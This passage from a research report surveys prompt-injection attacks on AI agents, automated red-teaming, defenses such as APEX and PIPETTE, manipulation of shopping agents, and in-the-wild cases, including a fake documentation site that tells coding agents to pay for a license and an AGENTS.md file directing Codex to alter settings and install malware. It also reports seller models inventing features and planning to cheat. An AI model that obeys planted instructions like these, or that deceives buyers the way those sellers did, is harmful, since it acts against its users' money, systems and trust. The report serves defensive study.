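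These rates probably overstate the danger to someone using Gemini. The planted instructions had harmless goals, such as recording a heart rate, and a model may follow those even if it would refuse to send money to a stranger. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to measure whether models follow planted instructions at all, and they point out that a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful one. They also switched off the defenses that Google runs outside the model. In a smaller test with AgentDojo's malicious goals and those defenses on, GLM-5.3 hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, although it had only 25 tries at each.

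### Whether developers can find the weaknesses first

A developer can search for an agent's weaknesses using the model's weights and private reasoning, and usually has more computing power than a thief. If that search found most of the weaknesses before release, outsiders would have few left to discover.

OpenAI has gone furthest in this direction with GPT-Red, which it announced in July 2026. GPT-Red sends a prompt to a target, reads the response and adjusts its next attempt (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models*, 2026). OpenAI trained it alongside a varied group of defending models, so that both kept improving. The Hacker News (2026) reports that on a test of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained with GPT-Red's help, failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier.

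*OpenAI Details GPT-Red*, a news summary, reports that GPT-Red beat human attackers by 84% to 13%. Nasr and colleagues had found the opposite the year before, though on different tests. The summary also reports that GPT-5.6 failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. That figure may understate the model's vulnerability to new attackers, because it had trained against GPT-Red, and the retrained Go programs lost to new adversaries after beating familiar ones. The summary adds that OpenAI still relies on people for attacks that use images or unfold over several turns.

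He et al. tested whether finding more attacks leads to better training. They used two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to search for prompt injections against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. They then trained fresh copies of each model on each collection, either by reinforcement learning or by having them imitate correct behavior.

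Next, they attacked the trained models with three methods that had played no part in the training. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful of the three hijacked. The last column is for attacks collected by the researchers' own program, PIPETTE:

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
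| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

In three of the four rows, PISmith's larger collection produced the model that was easier to hijack. But two of those differences are only one or two tasks, and the headline result, 19 against 11, comes from a single row. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The rates therefore apply to known weak spots rather than typical use.

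Size can't have been the problem, since PIPETTE's collection was the largest and gave the best results. He and colleagues blame a lack of variety. Once an attack program finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it earns rewards by repeating the trick on task after task. The cyclic adversary in Go also repeated one trick. Both published programs encourage variety but measure it by wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

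PIPETTE sorts successful attacks by strategy and pays a bonus for new ones. A language model estimates how fully the strategies found so far explain an attack, on a scale *E* from 0 to 1. The bonus is then

bonus = *S* × (1 − *E*)

where *S* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. A successful attack that known strategies explain almost completely, with *E* = 0.9, earns 0.1. One that they barely explain, with *E* = 0.2, earns 0.8. Multiplying by *S* stops the program from collecting the bonus for nonsense.

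Even a varied search may miss inputs that a different attacker would find. Jain and colleagues used three attacking models and counted the distinct inputs that beat each target. The best single attacker found 15 of the 25 that beat Claude Opus 4.6, 16 of the 30 that beat GPT-5.4, and 24 of the 53 that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. These numbers exaggerate the gap, because the three attackers together had three times as many contests as one alone, and two different inputs may exploit the same weakness. Still, a developer who searches with only one model should expect outsiders using other models to find inputs the developer missed.

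Developers have still made attacks harder by searching for weaknesses first. Within 150 tries, the strongest attacker succeeded in 97% of scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash and 13% against Gemini 4 Argon. Some of that improvement may come from other differences between the two models, but attackers who need many more tries are easier to notice, and some will give up. A developer can't treat a failed search as proof that the weaknesses are gone, particularly when a better attacking model may appear within months.

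### Defenses that held up

Several teams report defenses that withstood adaptive attacks. He et al. trained three models with one such defense, PIPETTE, and attacked them with two programs that could make about 250 attempts per task. The more successful program hijacked GPT-OSS-20B in 92.5% of 40 tasks before training and 10% afterward. The rate fell from 70% to 5% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 17.5% to 2.5% for Llama-8B. The trained models completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

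The attacking programs used a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to write their injections and had no instructions for getting around PIPETTE. PIPETTE might do worse against a stronger attacker, since Gemini 4 Argon withstood every attack by the Flash models but then failed against a stronger attacker. Results for Meta-SecAlign also depended heavily on the test. Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded 96% of the time, while He and colleagues' programs hijacked a Llama-8B version in at most 12.5% of tasks. However, the same programs seldom hijacked Llama-8B even without a defense.

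*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also combines varied training attacks with a check on whether each action follows from the user's request. It reports that six families of adaptive attack each succeeded less than 10% of the time on AgentDojo.

Other defenses restrict the agent's actions without changing the model. Progent does this with rules that a language model writes and updates for each task. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Progent's developers used GPT-4o to write the rules and attacked that step themselves. They reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

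Agents choose their tools by reading short descriptions of them, so an attacker who controls the description of a minor tool can influence how the agent uses an important one. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on five defenses, again with GPT-4o, and wrote some descriptions specifically to mislead Progent's rule-writing model. The defenses, including Progent, stopped some of the attacks but let many through. They propose a new defense, Tool-Guard, which separates tools that seem to have been influenced this way from the rest, and report that it withstood adaptive versions of their attack.

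*APEX* (2026) has the strongest reported result: three kinds of adaptive attack never succeeded against it. Before the agent reads any outside content, APEX turns the user's request into a fixed list of permitted actions and the allowed sources for each detail, such as an account number. It then blocks any action it can't justify from the list. An injection can still mislead the agent, but it can't add a payment to the list.

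How much such results prove depends on how thoroughly the attackers were optimized. *AutoDojo* (2026) compared attack programs on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, first with a limited training budget and then with the longer training the programs' developers had recommended. With the longer training, two of the programs did better against nearly every defense.

Some searches fail because they never find a first success to learn from. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another defense, reports that PISmith never succeeded against it in most configurations. PISmith therefore couldn't improve, and the paper does not count its failure as evidence that the defense is robust. An attacker might get around this problem by starting on an older, weaker model, as the Go researchers did, or by using partial credit, as Kurakin and colleagues did.

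Restrictions like those in APEX also leave attackers able to influence how an agent carries out actions its user has authorized, and more testing won't change that. A user who asks an agent to answer an email has authorized a reply, and APEX doesn't try to prevent the email's sender from manipulating what the reply says. Similarly, a user who asks an agent to buy the best toaster has authorized a purchase, so a seller can sway the agent's choice without making it do anything forbidden.

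## Simulated markets in which sellers manipulate buying agents

A seller who wants a shopping agent to pick its toaster can improve the description, reply faster than its rivals or invent an award. None of these methods requires breaking into a computer system, and many are legal. Researchers have built simulated markets to measure how much they sway buying agents. The best-known simulation tested tricks written in advance. In several newer ones, sellers revise their approach after seeing what the agents buy, which is closer to the search that beat KataGo.

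### Microsoft's marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market where language models act for both customers and businesses. In the larger version, 100 agents shop for invented customers and 300 represent invented businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors.

A customer's agent might receive a request for a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It searches a directory, which returns ten businesses per page, and decides which ones to message. Business agents can answer questions and send proposals that list items and prices, but only after the customer's agent contacts them. The customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying. The market has no reviews or refunds.

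The researchers score each purchase by what it is worth to the customer:

utility = *V* × *F* − *P*

*P* is the price. *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. *V* is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. If flautas cost $11 on average, *V* is $22, so a $10 plate at a restaurant that meets every requirement leaves the customer $12 better off. If the customer requires live music, the same plate at a restaurant without it counts as a $10 loss. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all purchases.

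When agents received the three best matches for each request, the best models came close to the highest possible welfare. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also tended to accept whichever offer arrived first. Depending on the model and the type of business, they chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. The least biased result, from GPT-4.1 choosing contractors, was 60% for the first proposal and 13% for the third. The percentages are all consistent with about 15 choices per model, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but every model that managed to make purchases favored the first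 proposal. The bias harms customers only when a later offer would have been better, but a business that knew about it could answer faster and charge more.

### Tricks written in advance

The researchers then had some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. They wrote five kinds:

- false credentials, such as a Michelin listing
- invented popularity, such as 50,000 satisfied customers and made-up reviews
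- warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants
- a basic prompt injection telling agents to always choose this business
- a stronger injection, styled as an emergency alert, claiming that rivals were closed or under investigation by the FBI

| Buying agent's model | False credentials and popularity | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
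| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The strong version took payments from honest restaurants |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | Manipulators received all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Clear effect | Manipulators received all payments |
| Qwen3-4B | Clear effect | Manipulators received all payments |

A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, rarely completed a purchase, so its results provide little evidence about manipulation. GPT-4.1's resistance is also uncertain. The paper counts it among the resistant models, but in a chart caption, Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a summary of the same experiments, calls it significantly more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

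These tests measure how susceptible buying agents are to particular texts. The manipulative businesses didn't see which customers they had lost, and they never tried a second wording. Bansal and colleagues note that their markets were static, with nobody learning from earlier results. Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-perfect record therefore resembles KataGo's record against crude handwritten attacks, which didn't expose the ring weakness.

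### One seller revises its listing

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, let a seller revise its product description once in response to a buying agent's choices. The agent first chose among eight products on a mock shopping page 200 times, with the positions shuffled each time. A second model, acting for the seller, saw the page and every product's share of the purchases. It rewrote the seller's description, under instructions not to invent features, and the buying agent then made another 200 choices.

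The seller's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The largest gain was 23.6 points, for an iPhone cover. The change was not statistically significant in three-quarters of the combinations of product and buyer, though with 200 choices per version, a gain of three or four points could easily go undetected. A seller who could try many descriptions and keep the best would presumably do better than the average, but Allouah and colleagues tested only one revision.

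Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *E-GEO*, ran a longer search for ways to edit text so that AI systems recommend it, a practice called generative engine optimization. GPT-4.1 rewrote one of ten Amazon listings, and a language model then ranked all ten for a shopper's request. Another model read the results and revised GPT-4.1's instructions, repeating this over 20 batches of listings.

The search mostly improved instructions that had started out bad. Asking for the style of an advertisement had lowered listings by 1.2 to 2.3 places. After optimization, instructions that started from that request left rankings roughly unchanged or raised listings by up to half a place. No optimized instructions gained more than 0.7 places on average with any ranking model. Using a more capable model to rewrite the listings helped more than the search did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, each given a one-sentence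 instruction, gained almost 0.6 places on average across the five rankers, about twice as much as GPT-4.1 with its best optimized instructions.

Bagga and colleagues also searched for manipulative rewrites that would escape notice. They instructed the ranking models to demote and flag misleading listings. Listings stuffed with superlatives were initially flagged 100% of the time and fell 4.1 places when GPT-5 did the ranking. After six rounds of optimization, the rankers flagged fewer than 8% of them, and they rose half a place. But the optimized rewriting instructions specified neutral, factual prose, so honest improvement had worked better than exaggeration. Six rounds is a short search, and a longer one might have found manipulation that the rankers missed.

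Other attacks have moved products much further. *SCI-Defense* (2026) studied 1,152 optimized attacks in which the seller added a persuasive argument to a listing. One, for a car engine hose, went through a shopper's supposed needs and disparaged rival products by name. The attacked products reached the top three in 57% of cases, up from 17% without the attack. Comparisons between such studies are unreliable. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of evaluation script alone could change the measured gain fivefold.

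Nimase and colleagues tested 15 attack methods on four ranking models under the same conditions. When the attacker didn't know the ranker's instructions, text optimized using the model's weights worked worst. Rewrites made without consulting the ranker did better, and text found by repeatedly querying the live system did best. Regular access to a shopping service may therefore help a seller more than a private copy of its model. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes how sellers can search for effective text using either the live system or a stand-in model.

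### When every seller revises

In those experiments, only one seller changed its text. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) let ten sellers change theirs at once. The sellers' products were real programs that fetch data from Amazon or Instagram. The researchers had run each program beforehand to learn which of 360 questions it could answer. The best Amazon program answered 92%, and four of the ten answered none.

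The buying agents, built on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, saw only a description of up to 300 characters for each program. All prices were equal. Before each of 19 rounds, each seller's language model saw a sample of its program's output, all current descriptions, and how often buyers had chosen each program in the previous round. Its only instruction was to get chosen more often.

The outcome depended on which model was the seller. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash claimed more than the programs delivered, but mostly kept to what the sample output showed. Buyers' success never ended more than seven points below its starting level, and in 11 of 16 markets it ended higher because fuller descriptions helped them choose.

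When Gemini 3.8 Flash played the sellers, about half the claims in each description did not appear in the output the seller had seen. The sellers copied whichever descriptions were winning until all ten looked much alike. Buyers then chose the first program on the list in 61% to 79% of cases. Their success rate fell from 77% to 40% on Instagram questions and from 89% to about 30% on Amazon questions, where choosing at random would have achieved 28%. Programs that answered almost no questions won a quarter to two-fifths of the sales.

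These sellers did little that resembles the search against KataGo. They had 19 tries, kept no memory between rounds and mainly imitated each other. The damage came from the descriptions losing their information, which even a cleverer buyer could not have recovered from ten nearly identical texts. Competition didn't help either. The theorem that protects inconsistent traders relies on rivals offering better terms, but prices here were fixed, so the sellers could compete only in what they claimed.

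In a shorter rerun with Gemini 3.8 Flash, adding one sentence that asked the sellers to claim only what their programs returned kept their exaggeration mild. Telling them that their revenue depended entirely on being chosen made the exaggeration worse. Vendors write these instructions and may prefer the second version.

### A seller trained against a frozen buyer

The closest parallel to the Go experiments comes from bargaining. *Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a seller by reinforcement learning against buyers that did not change. The seller had three similar products, three possible customers and seven messages in total. Each customer had a private value for each product and could buy only one. The seller's reward was its profit as a share of what it would earn by selling everything at list price, with a penalty for breaking rules such as quoting a price below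 cost.

In one recorded negotiation, a customer valued a video recorder at $147.60. The recorder had cost the seller $55.99 and had a list price of $169.99. The trained seller asked for $160, the customer offered $140, and the seller accepted. It kept $84 of the roughly $92 in total gains from the trade.

| Seller | Share of list-price profit captured | Share of products sold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 18% | 66% |
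| Qwen3-30B after training | 43% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39% | 73% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 38% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32% | 78% |

With a clear reward and extensive training, the small seller model extracted more money from these buyers than DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 did, though both have more than 30 times as many parameters. The KataGo adversary similarly beat its target with a fraction of the target's training.

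Some of the extra profit did not come at the buyers' expense. The trained seller made an offer on 84% of the most profitable pairings of customer and product, up from 55%, and matching people with products they value can benefit both sides. It also kept its advantage in larger markets with different prices, which suggests general bargaining skill as well as exploitation of one buyer. But the buyers in those tests were three versions from the same training run, so they may have shared weaknesses, and a seller using a trick that works only on them would have had much the same results.

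Training can also help the buyer. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer that bargained better than models more than ten times its size and also bargained well against hostile sellers. The frozen buyers in *Learning to Sell* came from that line of work, so a seller trained against them still improved even though they had practiced bargaining.

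A buying agent can lose money to a more capable seller even if the seller wasn't trained to exploit it. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger models won bigger discounts when buying and earned more when selling, and that the seller's model affected the result more than the buyer's. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which studied supply contracts, found that weaker models were more likely to sign deals that left them worse off than no deal.

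### How a seller's position differs from the Go attacker's

Like the Go attackers, sellers need only ordinary moves. They are entitled to write their own listings and make offers, and in Allouah and colleagues' experiment, rewritten listings gained sales without any invented features.

A seller can gain without the buyer losing, however. When they haggle over a price, each extra dollar for one comes from the other, but a clearer product description can win a sale that the customer is glad of. A seller looking for ways to raise sales may find such improvements first, as Bagga and colleagues did.

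A seller can usually test a shopping agent by subscribing to it, or practice on the underlying model. The seller doesn't know what each customer has told the agent, and may not know the platform's ranking instructions. Optimized text can still transfer between models. The rewriting instructions in *E-GEO* also improved results with GPT-5 and Claude, neither of which was used in the search for those instructions.

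Sales figures arrive constantly but are noisy. Suppose a product wins 10% of purchases and a new description would raise this to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the seller needs about 700 shopping visits with each version. Testing 100 descriptions this way would take 70,000 visits, which a large retailer might get in days but a small one might never get. Testing descriptions privately on a copy of the buying agent costs only model usage, so small sellers have more reason to do it.

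The listings that buying agents favor can also change. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model switched from preferring products in the bottom row of the page to preferring those in the top row. Rival sellers change their listings too, so a description that wins this month may lose the next even if the agent stays the same.

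### Reputation and platform rules

A seller may also want the customer to come back, and may have to obey a platform that can remove its listings. Most of the simulations leave this out:

| Simulation | How sellers adapt | Do rivals adapt? | Does cheating hurt reputation? | Platform enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Not at all | No | No | None |
| Allouah and colleagues | One revision | No | No | None |
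| Bagga and colleagues | Repeated optimization | No | No | Ranker told to demote misleading listings |
| Tang and colleagues | 19 revisions | Yes | No | No check on claims |
| Liu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | No rivals | No | None against hard bargaining |
| Yang and colleagues | Revision each round | Yes | Yes | Complaints lower ratings |
| Lei and colleagues | Memory of past rounds | Yes | Yes | Deposits in one version |

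Enforcement may be easy where a platform can check a claim. Tang and colleagues suggest that a store for data programs publish what each program actually returns, since the store can monitor it as it runs. Manipulative wording can also be easy to detect. In Nimase and colleagues' tests, a language model acting as judge could distinguish every effective method from ordinary text. Some platforms might instead rewrite all listings before ranking them. *SCI-Defense* points out that this weakens attacks but also alters honest sellers' text and doesn't identify which sellers to punish.

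Often the platform can't tell whether a shirt is organic or a jacket waterproof. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied this case. Competing sellers run by language models invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings even though their instructions told them to be honest. The researchers' remedy lowers a seller's rating according to complaints:

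penalty = *c* × (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

*D* is the share of buyers who complain, *r* is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall severity. The allowance *τ* covers mistaken complaints, which honest sellers get too. The factor *λ* makes penalties heavier for trusted sellers, because their customers check less and so complain less when misled. In the simulation, *τ* was about 7.5% and *λ* about 3.6. A seller with 7% complaints received no penalty. At 17.5%, the penalty for a seller with a perfect reputation was 4.6 times that for a seller with a reputation of 0.

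The sellers lied freely when lying carried no penalty and much less when it lost them sales. But the penalty had this effect only when a falling rating triggered a prompt to reconsider their behavior. Stating the rule in advance didn't produce the same self-correction. A seller trained on its long-run sales, like the one in *Learning to Sell*, might not need the prompt, but it would also have an incentive to find lies that customers don't complain about.

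Ratings give little protection against a seller who plans to leave. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with hidden product quality, in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. When the researchers asked sellers about their plans, all of them intended to cheat near the end, and 63% showed an intention to start again under a new identity. The paper cites a similar pattern among human sellers on eBay, whose negative feedback rises by 44% before they quit.

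Lei and colleagues then let sellers back their claims with a deposit. An honest sale of a high-quality product earned $4, and passing off a low-quality one as high-quality earned $6. But if the buyer successfully challenged the false claim, the seller lost an $8 deposit, for a net loss of $2. Cheating with a deposit therefore earns less on average than honesty once buyers successfully challenge more than a quarter of false claims. Average sales of misdescribed goods fell from 46 to 14 per run, and both sellers' profits and buyers' welfare rose.

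The deposits worked less well when messages among the sellers described a price war. Misdescribed sales then averaged 8 with deposits and 10 without, a difference well within the variation between the five runs. A seller under that pressure may risk losing a deposit later to make a sale now.

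## What measurements of real attacks show

Researchers built the attackers in these experiments to find weaknesses, so the experiments don't measure how often anyone builds such attackers outside a laboratory. Companies have been collecting real attacks for years, first on spam and phishing filters that use machine learning, and more recently on AI agents. Nearly all the attacks they describe are simple, perhaps partly because simple attacks are the easiest to find.

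### Spam and phishing filters

Companies used machine learning to block spam, malware and phishing pages long before anyone deployed AI agents. Researchers have published thousands of papers on how to fool such systems. Many of their attacks use gradients, which an attacker calculates from the model's weights. At a seminar in July 2022, people from industry repeatedly told the researchers that "real attackers guess."

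*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) compared research on machine learning security with evidence from companies. Of the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021, 88 were about attacking or defending machine learning. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time. The paper also reports a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, which found no incidents caused by gradient-based attacks.

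A security company then gave them data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages, and human experts had to check them. Most of these pages were simply unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked closely at a small subset, and the project's website offers screenshots of 100 evasive pages. PromptRiskDB, an online catalog of attacks on AI systems, lists the tricks they found:

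| Trick | Times found |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised login | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, which means many pages must have combined several tricks. Phishers have known these tricks for decades. The pages evaded the model that compares a page's appearance with that of real brands, but other parts of the company's system still identified them as phishing.

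This sample could easily miss an optimized attack. It contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, but an attacker who had searched thoroughly would try to produce a page that the detector classified as safe with high confidence. No expert would have checked that page. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge on their poster that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

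Their second case study describes Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers. The first layers block attacks that rely on volume, including repeated queries, and deep learning matters mostly in the last layer, which few messages reach. The filter's response is delayed, and spammers may not know that machine learning was involved. They therefore lack the clear feedback and the large number of attempts that helped the Go attackers. According to the poster, only a small portion of malicious actions get through, and those take a huge effort.

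The third case is a 2021 contest in which participants altered phishing pages to get them past a detector whose workings they couldn't see. They could query it as often as they liked, but ties went to whoever had used the fewest queries. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* reports that four teams earned the maximum of 70 points, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The participant who made the most queries, 110,222, came last with three points. The organizers had needed about 5,000 queries to reach the maximum in their own tests, even though their testers knew something about the system.

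The teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of phishing and web pages. The winners were the last of the leading teams to submit, so they may have needed fewer queries because they spent more time. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the number of queries alone is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes.

All three cases support the view that attackers of deployed systems mostly use simple tactics. But an attacker can search for weaknesses without computing gradients. The contest's best teams worked by hand, but they were still optimized adversaries because they used feedback from the target. The Go researchers also attacked KataGo using only its outputs, without computing gradients from its weights. Evidence that criminals don't compute gradients is therefore weaker support for the claim that they don't search for weaknesses.

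### Later studies of the same filters

The phishing data are from 2022, and researchers have since examined much larger samples. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023 that imitated 270 brands. Most of the detectors did much worse on these pages than their developers had reported for smaller, hand-picked collections.

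Ji and colleagues then examined 6,000 of the failures by hand. Many attackers again used simple tricks, such as deleting a logo or changing its color. One page replaced the lowercase "facebook" logo with "FACEBOOK" in a different font. Other pages closely copied genuine logos, or left out something a detector needs, such as the login form.

An attacker who left out the login form may have studied a detector, made a mistake, or copied the trick from another phisher. We can't tell from a finished page how many versions its maker tried, so even with 451,514 pages we can't count the phishers who were searching for a version that evaded detection.

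*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a 2026 paper on systems that detect network intruders, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients. It adds that outsiders can't see a deployed system's weights and that the owner doesn't let them query it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients could make random changes and keep whichever worked best.

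*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. It found that the six most-studied kinds of attack could all apply to systems in use, but that researchers often assume attackers have information they would rarely get in practice.

That finding may not carry over to AI agents. A spammer can't subscribe to Facebook's filter and read its verdicts, but anyone can subscribe to a coding or shopping agent, show it a web page and watch what it does. The record of spam and phishing is therefore evidence that criminals prefer low-effort methods when it is difficult to search for attacks that work, but weaker evidence of what they will do when that search is easy.

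### Google's scan of the public web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections on ordinary websites. The search used Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages, mostly from the English-speaking web. The snapshots include blogs, forums and comments but leave out most social media, because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling.

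The main difficulty was false alarms, since many pages quote prompt injections in order to explain them. If a filter wrongly flagged only one page in 100,000, a snapshot of 2 billion pages would produce 20,000 false alarms. Google narrowed the results in three steps:

1. A program searched for common phrases, such as "if you are an AI" or an instruction to ignore earlier instructions.
2. Google's Gemini model judged the purpose of each suspicious passage, and whether it belonged to the page's subject or seemed out of place.
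3. People checked the results.

Most of what remained fell into six categories:

| Category | What the hidden text tried to do |
|---|---|
| Pranks | Change an AI assistant's tone, for example |
| Helpful guidance | Get assistants to add relevant context to their summaries |
| Search optimization | Make assistants recommend one business over others |
| Deterrence | Keep AI agents off the site |
| Data theft | Make an agent send private information to somebody |
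| Destruction | Make an agent delete all the files on its user's computer |

Some attempts to deter AI agents were hostile. One site tried to lure them to a page that never stopped loading text, presumably to waste their resources. One of the search-optimization texts was elaborate and seemed to come from an automated marketing tool.

The texts aimed at data theft were few and crude, and Google's published example is a website author's experiment. The destructive texts were also simple, and Google thought its published example was unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data theft methods that researchers published in 2025. This absence is better evidence of low sophistication than the crude examples are, because Google already knew what the published methods looked like.

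The scan's first step makes it hard to judge how many sophisticated injections were on the web. Many of the optimized texts that beat defenses in the laboratory looked like routine office messages, with no telltale phrases. Suppose, for illustration, that a snapshot contained 1,000 crude injections and 100 optimized ones, and that the scan found 80% of the crude ones but only 5% of the optimized ones. Google would have found 800 crude injections and 5 optimized ones, so optimized injections would make up 0.6% of its findings but 9% of the injections in the snapshot.

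Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. If that pace continued, the number would triple in a year. But Google doesn't give the number of pages, so the increase could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Snapshots also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this.

Google expects more attacks, and more sophisticated ones, for two reasons. Earlier AI systems were unreliable at carrying out harmful actions even after an injection had misled them, but newer systems can do more, which makes them more valuable targets. Attackers have also begun to automate their work with AI agents, which lowers their costs. Both changes make an attack more likely to meet Herley's profit condition.

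Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also observed injections on websites and described them in *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026. The security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of real injections in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

### Attacks on agents that pay and write code

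By the summer, some attackers had a clear way to make money from injections. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler reported in July. In both, the attackers raised their websites' search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them. They hid instructions from people by putting them off-screen or in data that describes the page to search engines.

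One site posed as the documentation for a Python software library. It told coding agents that they could fix an error only by buying a $3 license key, then explained how to send the money to a cryptocurrency wallet. The key was worthless. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the authoritative DeBank site and rank it first.

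Zscaler tested both sites with its own agent, run on 26 models. Four of them, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, paid for the fake key. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the fake DeBank site as legitimate when they had no trusted information about the real one. When Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison, none of the models made that mistake.

Four models out of 26 is 15%, but the share of agents in use that would pay depends on which models people use and whether their agents can spend money without asking. The tests don't show that any customer's agent paid. They do show that an attacker could succeed against some models without searching. The first site apparently needed no special target, since it was also used to try to cheat human developers.

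At $3 a payment, an attacker would need 334 payments to recover the cost of even a $1,000 search. But a small charge has advantages, because an agent may be allowed to spend $3 without approval and its owner may not notice.

Two reports from August describe attackers preparing to do more. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, relays Amazon's warning that attackers are "beginning to probe AI-based code systems." Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for injecting instructions into agents. A tool that only packaged known phrases would make opportunistic attacks easier, while one that tested each injection on a copy of the agent and revised the failures would let people with no special skill mount optimized attacks.

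An attack from October specifically targeted Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes the attack file, which the security company Forever Security found in a customer's downloads folder. The file was named AGENTS.md, the name developers use for instructions that coding agents read automatically, and it looked like an ordinary set of engineering rules.

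According to the article's Chinese version, the file contained instructions for Codex to change its own settings for the whole computer, connect to a server the attacker had chosen and install a malicious software package. Codex follows such files only in trusted folders, but a downloads folder counts as trusted once the user has worked in it. Forever Security's own product stopped the package before Codex could install it. The researchers didn't know how the file had reached the folder, but they note that a website can put a file there without the user clicking anything.

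Whoever wrote the file knew how Codex stores its settings and finds its instructions, and adapted the injection to that product. Most of the pages in Google's scan were not adapted to a named product. The attacker could have learned these details from Codex's documentation or by using it for an afternoon, so the file doesn't prove that they tested many versions.

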